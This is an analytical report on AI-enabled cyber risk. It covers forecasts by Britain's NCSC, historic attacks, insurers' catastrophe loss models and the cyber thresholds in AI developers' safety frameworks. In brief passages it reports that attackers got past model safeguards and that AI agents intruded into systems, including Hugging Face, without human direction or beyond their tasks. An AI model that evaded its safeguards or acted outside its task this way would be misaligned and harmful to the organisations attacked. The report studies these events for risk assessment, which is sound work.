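None of the four numbers alone accounted for most of the increase. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running harmful code and doing the final damage, although the estimates varied widely within each stage.

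Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. They published them so that specialists could see where they disagree. This is a good reason, because two people who argue over whether AI makes ransomware "much worse" may never find out why they differ. If one expects twice as many gangs and the other expects the same gangs to succeed more often, they can at least look for evidence on each point.

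The inputs are a more serious problem than the method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60%, and both were released before the paper. The highest BountyBench score it reports is 12.5%. Models have since completed attacks on entire simulated networks, so the estimates for "current" AI describe systems that are long out of date. The estimates for AI that solves every benchmark task are probably closer to the present, but the risk model doesn't cover anything more capable. On a benchmark of 40 puzzles, a model that solves them all gets the same score whether or not it can also run an intrusion for fifteen hours.

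Neither benchmark tests phishing or other ways of deceiving people. The estimators had to judge those steps from scores on code, which may be weak evidence of how persuasive an email is. SaferAI also assumed that attackers have full use of the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have defeated its safeguards or because they run a modified open-weight model. This assumption is still too pessimistic for the strongest models, at least until open-weight models match them.

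### The probability terms in British forecasts

Analysts at Britain's NCSC combine secret intelligence with industry knowledge and published research, and give each judgement a standard term for its likelihood. Each term stands for a range of probabilities on a yardstick that British intelligence analysts share. The NCSC does not publish estimates of loss.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
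| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

An event rated "unlikely" on this scale should still happen about three times in ten, although in everyday English the word may suggest that it can be ignored. A "highly likely" event should fail to happen about one time in seven. A single forecast therefore can't show whether the analysts use these terms accurately. Testing that would take dozens of forecasts, each about an event clear enough for people to agree afterwards on whether it happened.

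Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, use the words "almost certainly". One of them is that insufficient security will almost certainly give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI, a claim that is hard to imagine being false.

### From phishing to finding flaws

The NCSC's expectations have changed a lot in under three years. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, expected AI to help attackers mostly with studying targets, deceiving people and sorting stolen data. Novices would gain most, from a low base, in phishing and stealing passwords. Writing malware and finding flaws would still depend on human experts, and no type of attacker would get more than minimal help with moving through a network. The report expected advanced uses to remain limited to attackers with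 money, expertise and good training data, and it assumed no major AI breakthrough in the period it covered.

By May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had shifted its focus to AI-assisted vulnerability research, which it judged highly likely to be the most significant development up to 2027. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their announcement, and the agency thought it almost certain that AI would shorten that time further. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it expected a divide between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not.

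The NCSC extended its outlook to 2028 in November 2026, with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that, in the review, the agency rates it highly likely that by 2028 a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure will involve malware powered by AI. The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations by then. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure.

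### How the earlier forecasts have held up

Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts from 2024 and 2025.

| Published | Forecast | Term | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks over two years | Almost certain | Unclear |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Right, as far as is publicly known |
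| January 2024 | AI gives little or no help with moving through networks over two years | None given | Right for most attackers, wrong for a few |
| May 2025 | AI improves existing methods and does not create new ones | Highly likely | Right so far |
| May 2025 | Criminals get round the limits on AI tools made for security testing | Highly likely | Largely right |
| May 2025 | Someone develops fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Arguably happened |

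The forecast made with the most confidence is among the hardest to check. British incident totals can't confirm or refute it, because they don't show how much AI contributed. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had learned to use AI. But attacks can also increase for other reasons, so such increases would be weak evidence for the forecast.

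The experiments with volunteers suggest that the NCSC was right about phishing. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary of a later annual review, the agency reported that attackers had produced fully automated phishing campaigns aimed at particular people and had automated some stages of attacks. The agency was assessing its own forecast, although it probably saw more of the evidence than anyone else.

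The forecast about movement through networks fits the accounts that Anthropic banned, few of which used Claude for this purpose. It does not fit the extortion campaign or the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which an agent did much of this work. The analysts expected attackers to need their own data and trained models, but the attackers in both campaigns used a coding agent sold to the public. The NCSC had, however, judged it a realistic possibility, which is close to an even chance on its scale, that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread.

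In 2025 the NCSC wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. Eighteen months later, Google's analysts described an attack on French websites that they believed involved no human at any stage of the intrusion. That attack exploited recently patched flaws, so it was arguably not "advanced", a word the NCSC did not define. It is harder to argue this about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*, OpenAI concluded that capable agents can get into other organisations' systems without human direction. However, nobody had developed those agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is slightly outside what the NCSC was forecasting.

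The NCSC's probability of around 30% was not necessarily wrong just because the event happened. Its reasoning has held up less well, because people turned out to be less necessary than its analysts thought. They did warn in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

### How soon the forecasts to 2028 may come true

Some of the latest forecasts seem cautious. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying in June 2026 that it was highly likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology in Britain's infrastructure. Two months later, American agencies reported AI-written scripts that exploited known weaknesses in industrial controllers. Those controllers were in the United States, so the forecast had not strictly come true, but the same method could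 also work in Britain.

The forecast about ransomware is a little harder to meet. The 2025 extortion campaign reached healthcare providers and emergency services, but the criminal did not encrypt their files. An ordinary ransomware gang that used AI-written malware against a hospital would fulfil the forecast, even if the hospital recovered in a day. A national blackout is far less likely, and the NCSC gave no such probability for one.

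Estimates also lose precision when they reach the public. RUSI, which hosted Horne's June lecture, summarised his "highly likely" as "likely", which lowers the probability on the yardstick from 80–90% to 55–75%. In November the headline of Burrows (2026), *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, presented a probability as a certainty, though the article itself uses "likely". Horne's best-known warning was of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (2026). "A real prospect" is not a yardstick term and could mean 20% or 80%.

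Horne's most vivid example is an attack in October 2026, when hackers turned up the temperature in the refrigerators of French supermarkets and the food thawed. He told Burrows that the attack did not use AI and that the equipment was obsolete, connected directly to the internet and protected by default passwords. The attack shows that this equipment was vulnerable, which supports his argument because he expects AI to make it easier to find such equipment in large numbers. That effect of AI is still a forecast.

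The NCSC also expects attackers to use AI more for scaling up known methods than for finding new flaws. This may be the forecast that progress in AI is most likely to overturn. Burrows reports that the week before, governments and companies had been working on urgent updates after the AI-assisted discovery of two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. Attackers may still prefer old flaws, which they don't have to search for, while so many organisations leave them unpatched. On 1 December, four weeks after the annual review, the NCSC wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

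### Two warnings measured in months

Other official and industry warnings have had shorter timelines and no probabilities. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) addressed business and government leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

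The agencies' forecast names no event, number or date, so nobody will be able to show that it was wrong. Their purpose was to get executives to act, and for that the advice matters more than the forecast. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the advice: disconnecting systems that don't need to be reachable, installing patches faster, replacing old technology, restricting access to critical systems, and rehearsing the response to an attack. All of this would be worth doing even if the agencies had overestimated AI, so the vagueness matters less. A company deciding how much to spend, or what to do first, would still need something more exact.

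On 27 August, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter from OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. They asked AI developers to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, and asked governments to help coordinate and pay for defence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). TechInformed notes that the letter set no deadlines. The letter appeared the day after OpenAI published its technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face.

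Most of the letter's signers had something to gain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors among them. AI developers would supply the models that the letter recommends, possibly with public money, and security companies such as CrowdStrike sell the defences. Presenting AI as the remedy also suits developers who would prefer not to be asked to release their models more slowly. Banks and card companies such as Visa and Mastercard are likely targets and would welcome help from governments, but they have less reason to exaggerate the danger of another company's product.

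These interests matter more for judging the proposed remedy than the forecast, which was half right within three months. By late November the NCSC had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, and reports of data breaches in Japan had jumped, so attacks had probably become more widespread. There is less evidence that they had become more sophisticated, because the NCSC found ordinary tools and familiar weaknesses. Several of the signers watch attackers every day, through their own models or their customers' networks, which is a good reason to listen to them. But it also makes the forecast less impressive, because they may have been describing a trend they could already see beginning.

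These warnings come from overlapping groups and rely on common evidence, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent. If that evidence is misleading, the experts will all be wrong together. The NCSC is one of the Five Eyes agencies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike signed the letter and also published many of the case reports that everybody else relies on. SaferAI's paper also overlaps with the earlier research, because Heiding, who led the phishing experiments, is a co-author.

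### Rare disasters and attacks without an attacker

Experts learn to estimate well when events often prove them right or wrong, as happens every week with ransomware but not with national disasters. Suppose the chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 trillion is 0.1% a year. The expected yearly loss is $1 billion, the same as from 2,000 thefts of $500,000 each. If the true chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is only $100 million. The probability of fifty years without such an attack is about 95% at the higher chance and 99.5% at the lower one, so experience would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

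Of SaferAI's scenarios, the sabotage of a large infrastructure site comes closest to a catastrophic attack. Even in this scenario, SaferAI favours attacks that have happened before, so unprecedented ones are less likely to be covered. It measures harm in dollars, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure may kill people.

Unintended AI attacks don't fit the formula as it stands, because it begins with the number of people who want to attack. One could keep the same multiplication but replace attackers with AI agents at work, and attempts with the times an agent strays outside its task. But there is no baseline from earlier years, and the only published rates come from hacking tests with some safeguards removed.

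## What past disasters and loss models say about catastrophic attacks

By early December 2026, nobody had shown that an AI-enabled cyberattack had caused a catastrophe. But on 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI (Pylas and Eastwood, 2026, *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead*). The evidence about a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack is indirect and comes from older disasters, one large accident, and insurers' models of losses that haven't happened.

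How close past cyberattacks have come to catastrophe depends on the definition of catastrophe. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophic harm, and notes that people don't typically regard cyber risks as catastrophic. No cyberattack has come anywhere near that level of harm. Some have come closer to a lower threshold, very large losses across an economy.

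| Event | Harm | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Engineers restored power by hand |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity lost for an hour | Engineers restored power by hand; part of the malware failed |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries; estimates of up to $4 billion | A researcher found an off switch |
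| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion | It moved through company networks, not the open internet |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 (accident) | About 8.5 million computers | The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £196 million in direct costs; far more across the economy | The attack hit one company's systems |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Destroyed data and equipment settings; no loss of heat or power | Security software; generators that kept running |

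Published work describes three main ways a cyberattack could cause greater harm: malware that spreads beyond its intended victims, damage to physical equipment, and exploitation of a flaw that many organisations share.

### Spread beyond the intended victims

WannaCry was ransomware that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone having to open a file. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, so it mostly reached organisations that had not installed the patch. In England it disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*. It stopped because a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, quickly registered a web address he had found in its code. Each new copy checked for that address and shut down if it got an answer. This check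 was a mistake by the attackers that others could avoid.

NotPetya began six weeks later in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but it destroyed data permanently, and Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. It also crippled foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. The malware searched for victims inside the networks it had already reached, so it was largely limited to companies with some connection to Ukraine. Maersk rebuilt its systems in about ten days, helped by a copy of essential records that survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there.

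NotPetya also harmed businesses it never infected. *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk* gives the example of companies whose deliveries were stuck in ports that the crippled shipping company controlled. It suggests that a similar infection at a large global bank could halt trading or destroy confidence in banks, though no such case has been observed.

An attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the British carmaker, stopped production for about five weeks from the start of September 2025. Although the attack did not spread beyond the company, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates such events, counted about 5,000 affected organisations, mostly suppliers and dealers, and put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion. The NCSC said the attack contributed to Britain's growth of only 0.1% in that quarter, as Constantin reports. But £1.9 billion is less than a thousandth of what Britain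 produces in a year, and production resumed in stages once the company had restored its systems.

### Damage to physical equipment

In December 2015, hackers caused the first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack by opening circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had spent months inside the companies' networks. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

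A year later, malware cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. *CRASHOVERRIDE* (Slowik, 2019), a study for the security company Dragos, argues that the attackers wanted to do much more. They also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment, which could have left the equipment open to physical damage when engineers restored the power. This failed, apparently because of errors in the code. If Slowik is right, a programming mistake did as much as Ukraine's defences to keep the blackout short, which is worrying because AI models are now good at finding such mistakes.

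Chin cites Stuxnet as a precedent for malware that damages machinery. Discovered in 2010, it reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Its makers wrote it for the particular equipment at that site, including Siemens controllers, which attackers also targeted in the United States in 2026. Chin describes how a malicious user with a capable model could attack infrastructure or supply chains, or lead to a conflict between countries. This is plausible, but Chin does not estimate the probability of any step.

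The closest recent attempt was in Poland, where attackers struck about 30 wind and solar sites, a manufacturer, and a plant that produces heat and electricity on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the official Polish account, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson. The attackers used wipers, programs that delete data, and investigators suspected they had used a language model to help write one of them. Security software blocked the wiper at the plant. The wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity.

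The British statement said 500,000 people could have lost power, but according to CERT Polska, the plant supplies *heat* to nearly half a million customers. Losing heat in a Polish winter is dangerous, but it is different from a blackout, which would have had to result from the attack's effect on the grid as a whole. The attribution is disputed. CERT Polska blamed a group connected with Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos had named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News.

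In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant in December 2025. They got in through a private mobile-data network, a route investigators had not seen before. Early reports of an attack on infrastructure may therefore understate how much the attackers tried.

### A flaw that many organisations share

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers by sending out an update to its security software with a data file that did not match what the software expected. According to *Triple threat*, a study by the insurance companies Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re (Georgiou, 2024), the whole computer crashed instead of one program because such software has deep access to Windows. Microsoft counted about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, banks and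 hospitals. The analysis company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft.

Deleting one file fixed the computer, but staff often had to go to each machine to do it. Georgiou notes that the update arrived during the working day in Asia and the Pacific, and that a fix was available before most Americans started work. An attacker could choose a worse time and would have no reason to leave the data intact. But an attacker would first have to get a harmful update past the supplier's checks, which CrowdStrike's own staff did by accident.

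Encryption methods are shared even more widely. Banks, websites and messaging services rely on a few standard ones, so a practical way to break one would affect organisations whose systems otherwise have little in common.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack would let a quantum computer solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The work required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential growth that makes encryption safe.

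The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of specialists, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards in this family (*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*). The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers threaten the older methods too. On 3 December NIST, which publishes the standards, said it remained confident in them.

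A separate warning the same week concerned encryption already in everyday use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that unpublished discoveries had led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The British agency said these discoveries had nothing to do with Anthropic's papers. Outsiders can't judge them until somebody publishes the details. Both sets of findings show that varied computer systems offer little protection if they share the same mathematics, but neither shows that an attacker can now use that dependence to do damage.

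### How insurers put a price on a catastrophe

Insurers need to estimate losses from cyber events that could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. A truly systemic event has not yet happened, according to an industry executive quoted in Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*, so insurers cannot check their loss models against a real case.

The most quoted figure comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. Lloyd's' *Lloyd’s systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to $3.5trn* (2023) imagines an attack on a major payments system, at three levels of severity:

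| Severity | Probability | Loss to the world economy over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | Not given in the release |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average of the three losses, assuming one of them happens. Without that assumption, the expected loss is $140 billion, the sum of each loss multiplied by its probability. More than half of that comes from the mildest version ($2.2 trillion × 3.32% is about $73 billion), while the extreme version contributes only about $19 billion. The world economy produces more than $500 trillion in five years, so the $3.5 trillion average is less than 1% of output and the extreme loss is about 3%.

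Lloyd's describes the probabilities as the chances over the next five years, but also calls the major version a 1-in-30-year event. Such an event has a 3.3% chance of happening in any single year and about a 16% chance over five. If the percentages are really annual, the expected loss over five years is almost five times the published figure.

A more basic limit is that the model assumes the payments network has already failed and works out the consequences, with full recovery by the third year. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that most payment companies run their own software and may have few dependencies in common, so an attack would need to be extremely sophisticated to have systemic effects. The trillions in modeled losses are therefore good evidence of how much depends on payments, but hardly any evidence that an attacker could stop them.

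Georgiou's study starts earlier, by dividing the attack itself into four steps (getting in, gaining wider permissions, spreading and doing damage) and estimating the share of companies at which each one succeeds. As an invented example, suppose each step succeeds at half the companies exposed to it. About 6% would then suffer the full attack. If AI raised the success rate of each step from 50% to 60%, that figure would roughly double to 13%, and insurers' losses from those companies would also double. The study's own tests confirm that a 50% increase in the number of companies reached raises the total loss by 50%.

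| Scenario | Insured loss | Compared with a year's premiums of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful update to widely used software | About $28 billion | 200% |
| Malware that spreads by itself | About $35 billion | 247% |
| Attack on industries that rely on industrial control systems | About $13 billion | 92% |

The researchers chose extreme values, close to the most they thought technically possible, and concluded that the insurance market would survive any of the three. They gave no probabilities because no data could support them. They needed many rounds of discussion to agree on how long a mass outage would last.

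The industrial attack costs least partly because it reaches fewer companies and partly because most of its victims suffer little damage. About 73% of the loss comes from companies where the attackers got in but failed to stop the business. The estimate also covers only insured losses, and according to the study, the wider economic loss could be significant. Insurers limit what they pay to any one customer, so a town without water might cost them less than ten thousand small firms without email. Insurance models are therefore a poor guide to the kind of catastrophe most likely to kill people.

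Other estimates are of similar size. Insurance Insider's *Global 1-in-200-year cyber industry loss could hit $46bn* reports a figure from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that was 38% higher than the broker's estimate a year earlier. Such a large increase suggests that the models are unsettled. The rating agency AM Best has also noted that the models' assumptions vary widely, according to Araullo (2025) in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*.

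Some of those assumptions come from asking specialists. Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* describes a survey of 93 experts, most of whom thought that severe malware could infect a quarter of all systems worldwide and fully compromise 15%. A quarter is more than 25 times the share of Windows machines hit by the CrowdStrike outage. The experts did not foresee an event that fully compromised more than half of all systems. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* reports that they expected severe malware to take about a week to reach 5% of systems, and considered 12 hours extreme but not impossible. They gave these answers by mid-2025, before any AI model could cross a simulated company network without help.

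Cheap insurance against ordinary cyberattacks is compatible with a real risk of a disaster that no policy would pay for. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports a fourth consecutive year of falling rates, and Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found in October that warnings from the head of JPMorgan had not changed this. Insurers lose money when they are wrong, so their prices are some evidence that the danger is small. But prices also fall when insurers compete for customers, and they reflect only the losses that insurers would have to pay. A study by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics, summarised in Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026), holds that the most extreme accumulation of cyber losses is by definition too large for private companies to carry.

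### Whether AI removes the limits on earlier attacks

Earlier attackers could seriously damage only a few places at once because they needed skilled people, months of preparation and knowledge of each site. The argument that AI makes a catastrophe more likely starts from this limit, which would disappear if AI cheaply supplied the skill, preparation and site knowledge.

The argument is most convincing about skilled labour. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which is within the budget RAND attributes to a criminal syndicate. But those attempts might all fail against a defended network, and the attacker would also need such a model without its safeguards.

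Preparation has become faster too. Astra's median run took about 15 hours, while the attackers of Ukraine's grid spent months in their victims' networks. A direct comparison is difficult, though, because the attackers used some of that time to learn how operators ran a real grid, and AISI's range had no grid.

On present evidence, AI has weakened the need for site-specific knowledge less than it has weakened the other limits on attacks. Experts told Sabin that AI shortens the study of specialised equipment, and a model has completed AISI's Cooling Tower range. Georgiou's study assumed in 2024 that moving from an office network to industrial equipment was difficult, especially for an automated attack. The Cooling Tower result suggests that this is now less difficult than the study assumed. Still, a manual explains what a controller can do, but an attacker also needs to know what it is connected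 to at a particular waterworks and how the staff will respond when it malfunctions.

Sceptics can argue that people recover quickly, which kept the Ukrainian blackouts to hours and Maersk's paralysis to days. Most of the insurers' experts also thought a broad cloud outage of more than 72 hours unlikely. The argument is strong for the attacks seen so far, and AI doesn't stop an engineer from closing a breaker by hand. It is weaker when many places are damaged at once, because they need the same specialists. Some companies took days to repair their systems after the CrowdStrike outage, even though the fix was known. Recovery also takes much longer if equipment breaks, which the attackers in Kyiv may have intended.

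Differences between systems also protect society. Malware that relies on one flaw can't affect systems without it, which is why payments would be hard to bring down. AI could erode this protection, because an agent can look for a different weakness at each target. The agents in the 2025 spy campaign did this at about thirty organisations, but only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Deterrence works best against the most capable attackers. A state that caused mass deaths could expect retaliation, and a ransom gang has little to gain from a ruined economy. Yet the threat of retaliation did not prevent the midwinter attack on Poland, a NATO member. Deterrence also can't prevent harm that the attacker did not intend, such as NotPetya's spread to Russian companies.

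Defenders also use AI. Jim Williamson, who runs the insurer Everest, said in June 2026 that "we are in the same arms race we were before AI" (Sclafane, 2026, *Mythos Myths*). He may be right about large companies that can repair flaws within days. His claim is less persuasive for power stations and waterworks, whose old equipment is hard to patch and can't simply be switched off. He also made it before attacks rose that autumn.

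The step from intrusion to catastrophic damage has the least evidence behind it. Tests and real cases now support the claim that AI can carry out many intrusions cheaply, but none shows that anyone can turn those intrusions into damage that is simultaneous, lasts for weeks and outpaces repair. Past events had some of these features, but none had all three. The CrowdStrike outage was simultaneous, and Jaguar Land Rover's shutdown lasted for weeks. An attacker able to cause such damage would also have to want to, or do it by accident through carelessness, and there is no good estimate of how likely either is.

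Governments could gather the missing evidence about recovery without waiting for a disaster. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7 finance ministers agreed in October 2026 to rehearse AI attacks on banks. They plan tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their decisions, but a rehearsal could be more informative if banks had to restore their systems from backups. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. The prices would show how much insurers' assumptions differ.

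## Which attacks AI developers' safety frameworks cover

Companies that build AI models can decide who gets access to them and with what protections, and they set out their rules for this in safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that all its member companies had published frameworks that treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger protections. The developer tests a model and, if it has crossed a threshold, adds the protections before going further.

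### The wording of the cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of cyber capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal".

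OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds describe only what the model can do and how well protected the target is, not who the attacker is. Its thresholds for biological weapons, by contrast, distinguish novices from experts. At the High level, OpenAI worries about a much larger volume of existing kinds of attack. At the Critical level, it worries about a single actor who hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

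OpenAI wants to prevent harm on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, far below that dollar threshold. The High level can still cover ordinary crime if AI makes enough of it possible, since 400,000 thefts of $500,000 each would total $200 billion.

A model rated High needs security against theft, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. A model rated Critical also needs protection during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had written standards for that protection.

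Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The threshold does not specify an attacker or target, or quantify "severe", so its meaning depends heavily on the tests, which Google DeepMind bases on particular threat scenarios. The company also sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach the cyber threshold. Before releasing a model that has crossed the cyber threshold, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough.

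Google DeepMind also recommends security against insiders and well-funded groups outside government. It accepts that states might want to steal such a model, but argues that stronger security would probably slow innovation too much to be justified, because automated defences could help society adapt to a theft. That assumes defenders would act quickly, but many organisations are slow to install even existing patches.

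Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from outcomes and lists three for cybersecurity: cheaper or easier attacks, automated discovery and use of critical zero-days in popular software, and large-scale fraud, extortion and scams. Each counts only if it leads to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". The first outcome concerns a victim with security typical of its kind, and the second concerns flaws that a team of experts would need at least a month to find. Meta considers state and non-state attackers, both skilled and unskilled.

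Meta rates a model High if releasing it could contribute substantially to one of these scenarios. It rates a model Critical if continued development alone could do so, or if release would enable an otherwise impossible scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. Meta tests a version without safeguards, and two named executives assign the level. Release then requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate.

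One company's rating of a model can't be translated into another's. Meta's examples of abilities to look for include breaking into large, hardened networks without triggering detection. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical, but the model might fall short of Meta's example because in Irregular's tests it was much weaker at avoiding detection than at attacking.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no cyber threshold. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that pursue something other than what their developer intended. The lack of a cyber threshold is surprising because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public due to the model's hacking ability. One reason is that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" only for the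 most extreme harms, such as existential threats.

Anthropic does assess cyber offence, in tiers, in a separate compliance framework that it published to satisfy a California law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also names cyber risk as one of four catastrophic risks that legislation should address. Anthropic thus uses "catastrophic" more narrowly in its voluntary policy than when recommending legislation. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own tiers for cyber offence.

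The Chinese framework that Liu and colleagues apply comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. It has a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red line, beyond which development or release should stop. Assessors explicitly consider who or what poses the threat, as well as where the model runs and what it can do. In the first round of tests, from July 2025, no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but those models are now far behind the best.

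### OpenAI's first Critical models

OpenAI's cybersecurity risk ratings for its models rose quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. In September, GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security work, followed in November with the same rating, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High.

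OpenAI based Astra's rating on benchmarks and on tests by experts. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. During a benchmark of 20 recently disclosed flaws, it also used two that nobody had reported. These results are impressive, but they may not meet the definition of "Critical", which refers to "many" critical systems. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have chosen the stricter rating because the case was doubtful. Choosing the stricter rating would be sensible, but the rating would then depend more on OpenAI's judgement than on measured capability.

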